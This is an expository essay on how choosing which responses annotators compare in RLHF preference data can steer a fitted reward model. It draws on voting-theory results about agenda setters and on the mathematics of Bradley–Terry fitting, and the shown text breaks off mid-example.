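# Who Chooses the Comparisons in Preference Data, and How Much Power That Confers

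## How comparisons are chosen and turned into a score

Preference data show which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person, or another AI model, judged better. Developers train chatbots on such data because some qualities, like tact or clarity, are easy to recognise but very hard to write down as a rule. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect judgments, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Before the judgments are collected, someone or something has to decide which responses to compare. How far can that decision steer the result if every judge answers honestly? Voting theorists have long asked a similar question about the committee chair who controls the order of business.

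### From one judgment to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on language-model training, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example from February 2025. Two chatbots received the same prompt, "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Response A rhymes neatly, and its fish finds endless wonders in a small bowl. Response B is looser and mentions a three-second memory, and its fish looks forward to fresh flakes or perhaps a castle. The prompt has no correct answer. An annotator, the person or model who judges the responses, reads both and might pick A.

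Each record in the dataset holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but most developers discard that detail before training. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" only means better than the alternatives on the screen, so both responses could be bad.

Developers gather many thousands of these records and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score $r$. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

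$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two items have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances.

Suppose 300 annotators compare the two poems and 200 pick A. For each record, the reward model's training penalty is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The total penalty is smallest when the formula gives A a probability of two thirds, matching the observed rate, which happens at $r_A - r_B = \ln 2$, or about 0.69.

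The last step trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, state that in the ideal solution, a response's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to write either poem, then at $\beta = 1$ it ends up writing A twice as often as B. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to one, so B almost disappears even though a third of the annotators preferred it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn more generally that errors that look minor in the scores can grow large once a developer optimises hard against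 those scores.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, using the change in each response's probability as an implicit score. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so whoever picks the comparisons has much the same influence with either method.

### Where someone chooses

The annotator's click comes in the middle of a longer process, and other people make decisions on both sides of it.

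Prompts come mostly from users or annotators, and the developer filters them. Most prompts for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, came from customers, with a cap of 200 per customer, and some came from hired labelers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Elsewhere, developers often handpick the prompts, according to Dai and Fleisig (2024) in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. If nobody supplies prompts on a subject, the reward model has to extrapolate from other subjects.

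The developer also decides which model writes the responses, and at what settings. According to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), Meta's team generated the two responses for its Llama 2 chatbot using different variants of the model and different temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). Lambert reports that developers generally want responses from a recent version of the model they are training, because models have different writing habits. The compared responses then come from the model in training, so annotators will probably never see an answer that it has no tendency to write.

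Pairing usually follows a mechanical rule. Han and colleagues describe the common practice as generating a few responses per prompt and labeling either one pair or every pair. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team showed labelers only two responses so that it could cover more varied prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A full ranking covers every pair, so the only thing left to control is which responses are in the set.

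An algorithm can also choose the pairs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play video games and control simulated robots. They fitted several reward predictors and showed people the pairs of video clips on which the predictions differed most. On some tasks, this made performance worse. Han and colleagues propose generating a large pool of responses and assigning every possible pair a probability of being sent to an annotator. That assignment is the comparison distribution, and much of the chooser's influence comes from setting it.

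In some recent pipelines, whoever picks the pair of responses also more or less decides which one is preferred. For one of the datasets behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, the developers took every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a much smaller one, and no annotator compared them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that scores four responses per prompt. The highest-scoring response goes into the data as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and the other two are normally left out.

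The developer writes the question that annotators answer, often in consultation with the contracting firm that supplies the workforce. The question's wording can change which answer wins without anyone being dishonest. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness while collecting training data, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A useful answer with a false sentence in it could win under the first instruction and lose under the second. The answer scale also matters. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows ties with an eight-point scale that forces a preference.

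Finally, the developer decides which comparisons to keep and how much each one counts. Many of these decisions are routine. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people marked as impossible to compare. The LLM-jp-4 team dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the penalty within each prompt, so that a prompt with 36 pairs would not outweigh one with six.

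Other filters come closer to overriding the annotators' choices. The recipe in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removes any pair whose chosen response has a lower reward score than the rejected one. This helps training, but it presumably removes honest disagreement along with mistakes. The filter in *Users as Annotators* (2025) keeps the 80% of users who seem most attentive, and average reward scores rise by more than 10%. The test for attentiveness relies on a known quality gap between the models that wrote the responses, so a careful user with unusual taste might look careless. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent deployments reduce a split vote to the majority's answer before fitting a model, so a 200-to-100 split and a 299-to-1 split enter training as the same record.

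### Three groups that disagree

If the true win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, most of these decisions do little lasting harm. Any large enough set of comparisons that connects all the responses leads to the same scores, and the chooser affects only how fast the scores settle. So steering needs win rates that the formula cannot reproduce. The simplest example has three responses and three groups of annotators, each a third of the population:

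| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B with two thirds of the vote. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, also by two-thirds majorities. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a less tidy example with 23 voters, in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

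*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that no set of scores can express a cycle, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. When A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C equally often, the formula gives each winner a lead of 0.69. A should therefore lead C by 1.39 and beat it 80% of the time, but it actually wins 33%.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other. The three groups' rankings produce neither. If group 3 ranked A-C-B instead of C-A-B, A would be the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by a two-thirds majority, and C would be the Condorcet loser.

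Suppose the original groups are a committee that votes on two options at a time and eliminates the loser. The agenda is the list of options and the order of the votes, and whoever decides it is the agenda setter. If the first vote is A against B, A wins but then loses to C. If it is B against C, B wins but then loses to A. If it is C against A, C wins but then loses to B. So if everyone votes for the option they like better at each stage, the agenda setter can make any of the three win by bringing it in last.

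Preference data lack that knockout structure. A response that loses a comparison is not eliminated, and each annotator sees only a small fraction of the possibilities. Dai and Fleisig also note that an election has a fixed slate and produces a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has written yet. Results about agendas therefore do not automatically apply to preference data.

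A similar effect still occurs with a reward model. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the model's best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If they never compare C with A, the fit puts A first, B second and C last. Leaving out A against B gives B the top score, and leaving out B against C gives it to C. Whoever chooses the comparisons can therefore put a favourite on top just by dropping the one comparison it would lose.

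### What counts as the chooser's power

Every record in those three datasets is true, so this kind of steering differs from falsifying answers. A forger would have to flip more than 50 records to turn A's 200-to-100 win over B into a defeat, and an auditor could discover this by going back to the annotators. That check would not reveal a missing comparison unless the auditor noticed that nobody had been asked to compare C with A.

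Annotators can also misreport their preferences to try to change the result. Dai and Fleisig think this is less of a worry than in elections because there are so many alternatives. They cite work on a simpler learning problem, sorting items into two classes, where around 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to make a substantial difference.

Choosing the annotators is harder to separate from choosing the comparisons, because it also leaves every answer truthful. If a developer hires only group 1, A wins every comparison it enters. Ouyang and colleagues selected their roughly 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Reward models trained on answers from four fifths of the labelers predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Within that workforce, whose answers were used made little difference.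 But the labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through two firms, so the figure is weak evidence about the wider public. Some practices, such as filtering for attentive users, remove both people and comparisons.

The chooser's power is the set of outcomes the chooser can bring about while every annotator answers truthfully. We can find these outcomes by varying the candidate set and the comparison distribution while keeping the population of annotators, the question they answer and the fitting method fixed. An outcome can be the top-scoring response or the behaviour of the finished language model. The 1,024-to-one example suggests that a small change in the scores may produce a large change in behaviour.

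The chooser can put any of A, B and C on top with the three original groups, but has much less power with the altered group 3. No mix of the three pairs puts B or C above A, and leaving out A against B only produces a tie between them. To make B the outright winner, the chooser has to leave A out of every comparison. A's protection depends on the margins all being two thirds. Fitted scores track average win rates, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so a Condorcet winner can score below another option when the margins are uneven.

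Power in this sense does not require a motive. A rule that discards pairs of responses with very different lengths has this power, and so does an algorithm that selects pairs on which reward predictors disagree, even if nobody has worked out which responses it favours.

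## What voting theory proves about agenda setters

In the three-group committee, the option that enters last wins if members vote sincerely, meaning they vote for the option they like better at each stage. Members who look ahead can change which option wins, but the setter keeps her power.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's preferences and the full order of votes, which is A against B and then the winner against C. A strategic voter works backwards from the last vote. If A wins the first vote, it will lose to C, but if B wins, it will beat C. So the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they vote for B, and B wins overall. Group 1 votes against A, its favourite, because a first-round win for A would lead to C, the option the group likes least.

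The same reasoning works for the other two orders:

| First vote | Enters last | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters are strategic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

Every option appears in the last column, so the setter can still get any result she wants by choosing a different order. But she has to know both what the voters prefer and whether they look ahead. If she wants C and brings it in last, she will get B if the voters are strategic.

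Annotators are probably closer to sincere voters. They usually judge one comparison without knowing which others the developer has planned, so they can't reason backwards from later ones.

### Majorities that lead away from the centre

A setter with only three options can move a committee only so far. To study larger sets of options, political scientists treat each policy as a point in space, with, for example, school spending on one axis and road spending on the other. Each voter has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever policy is closer to it.

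McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that with such voters and two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other unless some policy is unbeaten. Unbeaten policies are very rare. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain this rarity using median lines, which have no more than half the voters on either side. A policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, which requires an almost perfectly balanced arrangement of voters.

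An example with three voters shows how a chain moves outward. The voters, Top, Left and Right, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from the centre, where the current policy is. The centre's mirror image across the line joining Left and Right is as far from each of them as the centre is. A policy just short of that mirror image is therefore slightly closer to both voters than the centre is, so they vote for it and Top loses. The setter then repeats the move with whichever side of the triangle, extended if necessary, is furthest from the current policy.

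| Vote | In favour | Distance of the new policy from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Left and Right | 2.0 |
| 2 | Top and Right | 3.5 |
| 3 | Top and Left | 5.3 |
| 4 | Left and Right | 6.9 |
| 5 | Top and Right | 8.7 |

After five votes, the policy is about 7 units from Right, 9 from Top and 11 from Left. Each change won by two votes to one, yet all three voters would prefer the starting policy, which was 2 units from each of them. A developer who keeps comparing a new version of a chatbot with the current one, and keeps whichever most judges prefer, is running a similar sequence. The fifth version might not beat the original, even if most judges preferred each version to the one before it.

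Later versions of the theorem assume less about voters' preferences. *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (Schofield 1978) proves one for smooth preferences, which need not depend on distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region. It also confirms that a setter can generally reach policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative, as in the triangle. Fiorina and Shepsle complained in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that these theorems had caused "much mischief" by making majority rule look chaotic.

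The setter's power depends on strong assumptions, though. Feld and colleagues list what the 1976 argument assumes. The setter knows every voter's preferences and can hold as many votes as she likes, with proposals as far apart as she likes. Voters act sincerely and will switch for even a tiny improvement. The existing policy enters the voting at the start.

The number of votes limits how far an agenda setter can move the policy. Feld and colleagues measure disorder by the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. One vote can move the policy away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. The triangle's yolk has a radius of 1, and five votes moved the policy out to 8.7. With a radius of 0.1, the same move would take at least 44 votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in large electorates, because adding voters probably shrinks it.

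Moving inward is much easier. From any starting policy, a setter can reach any point closer to the yolk's centre in at most two votes, even if voters are strategic. Moving outward gets harder still if each proposal must be close to the current policy. Feld and colleagues calculate that, with a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6 units, one vote can move policy outward by at most 0.58 units when it is 10 units from the centre, and by at most 0.2 when it is 30 units away. They suspect, but did not prove, that in two dimensions a limit on step size would eventually stop outward movement.

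So a setter who can call only a modest number of votes has far less power than McKelvey's theorem suggests. She can choose freely among fairly central policies, but to reach an extreme one she needs either a badly divided electorate or many votes.

### One offer and a bad default

McKelvey's setter relies on cycles, but Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, found that a setter can have power without them. In their model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes one budget, and voters either accept it or get a default that the law has already set.

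Suppose a school board faces three voters whose ideal budgets are $60 million, $100 million and $140 million, and each prefers whichever budget is closer to the ideal. In an open contest, $100 million would beat every other proposal. But the board never offers it. If the default is $40 million, the middle voter will accept anything up to $160 million, because $160 million is no further from $100 million than the default is. The high-spending voter will accept even more. The board needs two votes, so it asks for $160 million and gets it. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.)

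| Default budget | Largest budget that passes |
| --- | --- |
| $0 | $200 million |
| $40 million | $160 million |
| $80 million | $120 million |
| $100 million or more | None above the default |

The worse the default, the larger the budget the board can get. At a default of zero it gets $200 million, even though all three voters would prefer $140 million. Letting the board spend $80 million without voters' approval would reduce the final budget to $120 million. Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned that zero-base budgeting, in which every programme has to justify its spending from scratch, could raise spending on programmes that a majority would hate to lose. Oregon's experience with school budgets seems to fit. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that a higher default there sharply weakened the boards' threat.

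In this example, the middle voter is decisive at every default below $100 million only because the voters' preferences are symmetrical. Romer and Rosenthal give another example, about replacing a bridge, in which the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge improves. The official therefore needs detailed knowledge of the voters. The model also assumes full turnout and a single vote. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

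Still, the basic mechanism requires few assumptions. The board wins because the most popular budget is not on the ballot and the alternative is bad. An annotator who has to choose between a mediocre response and a terrible one is in a similar position to the voters.

### When the setter's options narrow

The school board would lose its power if anyone else could propose $100 million. When options lie on a single line, the median voter's ideal beats every other option as long as preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes options less and less as they move away from the voter's ideal in either direction. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces this result to the economist Duncan Black. The median voter and everyone who wants to spend less will reject a higher budget, while the median voter and everyone who wants to spend more will reject a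 lower one. With an odd number of voters, majorities cannot cycle and the median ideal is a Condorcet winner. The setter can decide whether it gets on the agenda, but once it's there the order of votes doesn't matter.

The original three groups' preferences aren't single-peaked, however A, B and C are ordered on a line. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle of three options last, but each of A, B and C is some group's last choice.

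In two dimensions, the protection mostly disappears because different majorities want to move policy in different directions. Miller draws an example with five voters in which four groups of three each want to replace the same policy. Chatbot responses differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution, among other things, so there is little reason to expect annotators' preferences to fit on one line.

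Legislatures can restore some order through their rules. In the Anglo-American procedure that Feld and colleagues describe, the existing policy normally enters the voting last, so any new policy has to beat it directly. That rule would have stopped the journey around the triangle, because all three voters would have chosen the original policy in a final vote.

Another remedy is to vote on one dimension at a time, as Shepsle (1979) considered in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. Suppose the triangle's voters settle the horizontal position first and then the vertical one. The median position on each axis wins, so the policy ends up halfway between Left and Right, 1 unit from the centre. Whoever defines the dimensions still has some influence, because turning both axes by 120 degrees would put the result at the middle of a different side.

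Strategic voting imposes a subtler limit if the setter has to announce her whole agenda in advance. A four-option example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, makes this easier to follow. The default is Z. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, and Z least. Three voters decide:

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
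| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W. If they vote sincerely, the setter gets W anyway by proposing Y, then X, then W. Y beats Z, X beats Y and W beats X, each by two votes to one.

If voters are strategic and the agenda is announced in advance, the setter can't reach W. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that under these conditions a setter cannot obtain any option that the default "covers". One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The default, Z, covers W because it beats both W and X, the only option that W beats.

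She can still get X by announcing X first and Y second. If X loses the first vote, Z will face Y and lose, and if X wins, it will beat Y. So the first vote is really between X and Y, and voters 1 and 2 choose X, even though voter 1 likes Z best.

The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers, which here means X, Y and Z. Miller proposed it in 1980 and suspected that it would limit a setter's power. Feld and colleagues, following later work by McKelvey, calculate that under these conditions the final policy can be at most four yolk radii further from the centre than the default. The triangle's setter could therefore get no further than 4 units out, however many proposals she announced. Jeffrey Banks found in 1985 that the limit can be tighter still, because strategic voting can reach only certain members of the uncovered set if every option has to appear on the agenda.

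In the original A, B and C cycle, each option loses to another that doesn't beat everything the first one beats. No option covers another, so covering doesn't limit the setter, who can still make any of the three win.

### Other agendas, and proposals in real time

These limits on strategic voting assume an amendment agenda, in which two options compete and the winner faces the next one. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that many real agendas, including those in the US Congress, take other forms. Their counterexamples show that the earlier limits don't carry over to these forms, and that a setter has more influence, even when voters are strategic, once she can use every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows.

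One alternative is the successive agenda, in which members vote yes or no on each option in turn and stop as soon as one passes. According to Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015), continental European parliaments more commonly use this type, while Anglo-American legislatures generally use amendment agendas.

Suppose the setter in the four-option example announces W, then X, then Y, with Z as the result if all three fail. In the last vote, Y would beat Z. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so X would pass if the process reached it. Knowing this, voters 1 and 3 accept W in the first vote because they prefer it to X. The committee adopts W, even though every voter would rather have kept Z. The voters and their foresight are the same as before, and only the form of the agenda has changed.

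In Ali and colleagues' model, the setter makes one proposal at a time and sees the result before choosing the next, instead of announcing an agenda in advance. She can respond to each result, but she can't make binding promises about later proposals. It isn't obvious whether this helps or hurts her.

In the four-option example, it helps greatly. With three rounds, she can propose Y, then X, then W, just as she would with sincere voters. The explanation for why strategic voters go along with this starts with the final round, when the setter will propose her favorite of the options that can beat the current policy. She would replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W.

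In the first vote, Y against Z, voters are in effect choosing between W and X. If Y passes, the next two rounds will take the committee to X and then to W. If Y fails, they will take it from Z to Y and then to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so they support Y. Y is voter 1's least favourite option, but voter 1 correctly foresees that supporting it will lead to W. In the second round, voters 1 and 3 face the same choice between final outcomes, so they support X over Y. In the third, they choose W over X directly.

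All three voters would be better off with Z than with W, and they could keep Z if they all agreed to reject every proposal, but the model doesn't let them make binding agreements. Ali and colleagues recognise that voting blocs might weaken a setter, but they leave the question open. This gap seems important, since legislators belong to parties that can enforce such agreements.

### Manipulability, and what happens without it

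The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every policy except the setter's favourite, there must be an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. In the four-option example, Y is such an alternative to Z, X to Y and W to X, so the condition holds.

Their main theorem covers a finite set of options and people who are never indifferent between them. If the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options, the setter gets her favourite in every equilibrium, from every possible default, if and only if the problem is manipulable. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies that nobody could improve on at any stage, given everyone else's. Because the result covers every equilibrium, no other consistent pattern of voting would keep the default in place when the problem is manipulable.

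How often the condition holds depends on the kind of choice:

- On a single line with single-peaked preferences, it fails unless the setter's ideal is the same as the median voter's.
- In two dimensions with voters who judge by distance, it fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals.
- In three or more dimensions with such voters, it almost always holds.

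The most surprising result is that, in three dimensions, a setter with extreme views can bring voters almost all the way to her ideal if she has enough rounds, even when the voters agree closely and the default policy lies among their own ideals. If she had to announce her agenda in advance, the outcome would have to stay near the default. A setter who faces a one- or two-dimensional choice can therefore gain by bundling it with another issue, even one on which she already has exactly what she wants.

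The problem also becomes manipulable if the setter can attach payments or local projects to a policy. Under simple majority rule, three rounds are then enough. In each round she can take one voter's share and still have a majority, because the other voters have no reason to object.

Without manipulability, the setter can get stuck at a policy other than its favourite. In the school budget case, once the board has $160 million, a majority will reject anything larger and the board doesn't want anything smaller, so extra rounds would not help. The setter also gets stuck at a Condorcet winner that isn't its favourite, because no alternative can beat it.

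Being able to make promises about later proposals can help a setter who would otherwise get stuck at an option she can't improve on. Ali and colleagues change the four-option example so that X beats both W and Z, and W beats Y. Starting from a default of Z, the setter now gets X no matter how many rounds there are. Voters know that she would propose X in the last round, so the majority that prefers X to W has no reason to accept a path leading to W.

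If the agenda setter could commit to proposing W and then Y, she would get W. A majority would accept W because they prefer it to Y, which would beat Z if W were rejected. Without a binding commitment, the threat to propose Y fails because she would rather propose X after a rejection.

The setter also needs a last round. Ali and colleagues return to the original four options and suppose that she can keep making proposals until she chooses to stop or loses a vote. Starting from Z, she can now get only Y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer Y to W and know that if they accepted X, she would then replace it with W, so they refuse to move beyond Y. With a known deadline, she cannot make another proposal after the last round, and she gets W.

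Ali and colleagues argue that deadlines are common in politics, because a legislature can't keep negotiating this year's budget after the year ends. An agenda setter may gain by inventing a deadline where none exists.

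## How comparison frequencies change a fitted reward model

Someone who chooses comparisons for a reward model can't eliminate a response the way an agenda setter can eliminate an option, because the developer fits the model to all the comparisons at once. Their order makes no difference, and a response that loses one comparison can make up for it in others. Unlike an agenda setter, though, the person choosing comparisons can mostly ignore strategic voting.

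A lopsided win also moves a fitted score much further than a narrow one, whereas a committee treats a 95–5 vote the same as a 51–49 vote.

Fitting a reward model also pools everyone's answers. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) point out that the Bradley–Terry model makes most sense for a single judge who perceives quality imperfectly, and they call treating a crowd as one such judge a "leap of faith". They describe a project in which researchers asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive an organ, fitted one model to all the answers, and used the scores to help prioritise patients.

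What the chooser controls, then, is how often annotators see each pair. The extreme case is never.

### Predicted wins must equal actual wins

Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that put response $i$ against response $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the true win rate of $i$ over $j$. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a win rate of $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose for now that there are plenty of data and that each response can have any score at all. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly must not reduce the training penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives one equation for each response:

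$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that $i$ actually wins, and the right side is the share that the model predicts it will win. The fitted scores therefore make every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the fit depends only on each response's total number of wins, not on which responses it beat. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists this property among the classic reasons for adopting the model.

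The equation becomes simpler if the developer draws both responses independently from one pool, in which response $j$ has share $q_j$. Counting a response drawn against itself as a tie, the condition is

$$\sum_j q_j\,p_{ij}=\sum_j q_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The left side is now the Borda score of $i$, its average win rate against the pool. The right side depends on $i$ only through $r_i$ and increases with $r_i$. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score, so the reward model ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was rating chess players in the 1920s.

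A Borda score depends on the pool. In the three-group cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two thirds each, A's Borda score works out as

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac16\,(q_B-q_C)$$

The other two follow the same pattern. With equal shares, all three responses score 50%. If B makes up 80% of the pool and the others 10% each, A scores 62%, B 50% and C 38%. A chooser who wants A to win can therefore fill the pool with B, the response that A beats.

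Often the pool consists of responses from the current version of the model being trained. A model that mostly writes B would produce data that put A first. If training then made it write mostly A, the next round of data would put C first, and the round after that would put B first. The top response would keep changing even though no annotator had changed their mind. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that developers have to relearn a reward model in each round because the distribution of responses has changed.

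### When frequencies make no difference

None of this happens if a single set of scores can reproduce all the true win rates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why by splitting the average training penalty into two parts:

$$\text{penalty}=\text{constant}+\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\;D\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

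The constant doesn't depend on the scores. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability is from the true one and is zero only when the two agree. The fit is therefore a projection that finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates, with each pair weighted by how often annotators saw it.

If some set of scores makes every $D$ zero, those scores minimise the sum whatever the weights are. Annotators could see one pair a thousand times as often as another without changing the fitted scores. The compared pairs must still connect all the responses, directly or through intermediates, to determine every response's score relative to the others. If annotators compare only A with B and X with Y, their answers don't determine how the scores of A and B compare with those of X and Y.

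Munos and colleagues prove the other direction. Suppose the responses come from a pool and the fitted win rate for some pair, $y$ against $y'$, differs from the true one. The predicted and actual averages for $y$ still balance, so errors on other pairs must cancel this one. Now increase the share of $y'$ in the pool. The error on that pair counts for more, the errors no longer cancel, and the old scores can't be the best fit any longer. (The theorem itself refers to the gap between $y$ and $y'$. The proof shows that at least one gap involving $y$ has to change, which is enough here.)

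Put together, the two results say that with ample data on a connected set of pairs, frequencies matter exactly when the model is misspecified.

Hamilton and colleagues give a simple test for this, called the product rule. For any three responses, it compares the product of the chances that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with the product of the chances that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. One set of scores can fit all three win rates only if the two products are equal. For the three-group cycle, they are 8/27 and 1/27, so the cycle fails the test badly. Win rates can also fail without a majority cycle, as a later example shows.

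Real preferences seem to fail it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and found a cyclic pattern larger than sampling noise could explain. This finding doesn't show how often the failure is big enough to change which response comes first.

More data won't fix a misspecified model. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial populations that lead to the same fitted scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry formula. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to their target in both populations, but the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points in the population that followed the formula and 6.6 in the other.

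With limited data, the choice of pairs matters even when the model is correct, because some choices give accurate scores from fewer comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, then tested them all on comparisons from one of those datasets. The model trained on that dataset was right 82% of the time. Two models trained on safety-focused datasets, which covered the test comparisons less well, were right 74% and 75% of the time. Coverage probably explains part of the gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators.

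Preference data satisfies the product rule automatically when a developer takes every chosen response from one generator and, independently, every rejected response from another. A Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first generator is to write it than the second. The Olmo 3 pairs closely resemble this kind of data, since a strong model's answer is always marked as chosen. Pukdee and colleagues note that suitable generators can produce any desired set of scores. A developer who labels data this way can therefore set the reward more or less directly, but only because no annotator can disagree with the labels.

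### Leaving out one comparison

In the three-group cycle, whoever chooses the comparisons can rank any response first by leaving out the one comparison it would lose. For example, leaving out the comparison of A with C gives fitted scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

For the missing pair, the model in effect multiplies the two-to-one odds of A over B by the two-to-one odds of B over C. This gives four-to-one odds, or 80%, for A over C, when the true figure is 33%. The mathematician Thomas Jech argued in 1983 that multiplying odds along a chain was the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues call this a little bold, and the cycle supports them, since multiplying the odds makes A the favorite over C when C is actually preferred.

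The developer would have trouble noticing the mistake. Both fitted gaps match the annotators' answers exactly, so checking the reward model on fresh comparisons of A with B or B with C would reveal no error. But if the language model was initially equally likely to write A and C, it would end up writing A about a million times as often as C at a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, even though two thirds of people prefer C.

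The chooser doesn't have to leave the comparison out altogether. Suppose annotators see the other two pairs 100 times each for every group of A–C comparisons shown here:

| A–C comparisons | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted rate of A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0 | 58% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 43% |

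Halving the number of A–C comparisons puts A first, and doubling it puts C first. But the scores are much closer together than in the first row, so a check on all three pairs would be more likely to reveal the problem.

With a fourth response, leaving out pairs can even overturn a preference that everyone shares. Consider three equal groups again:

| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
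| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | A | B | D |

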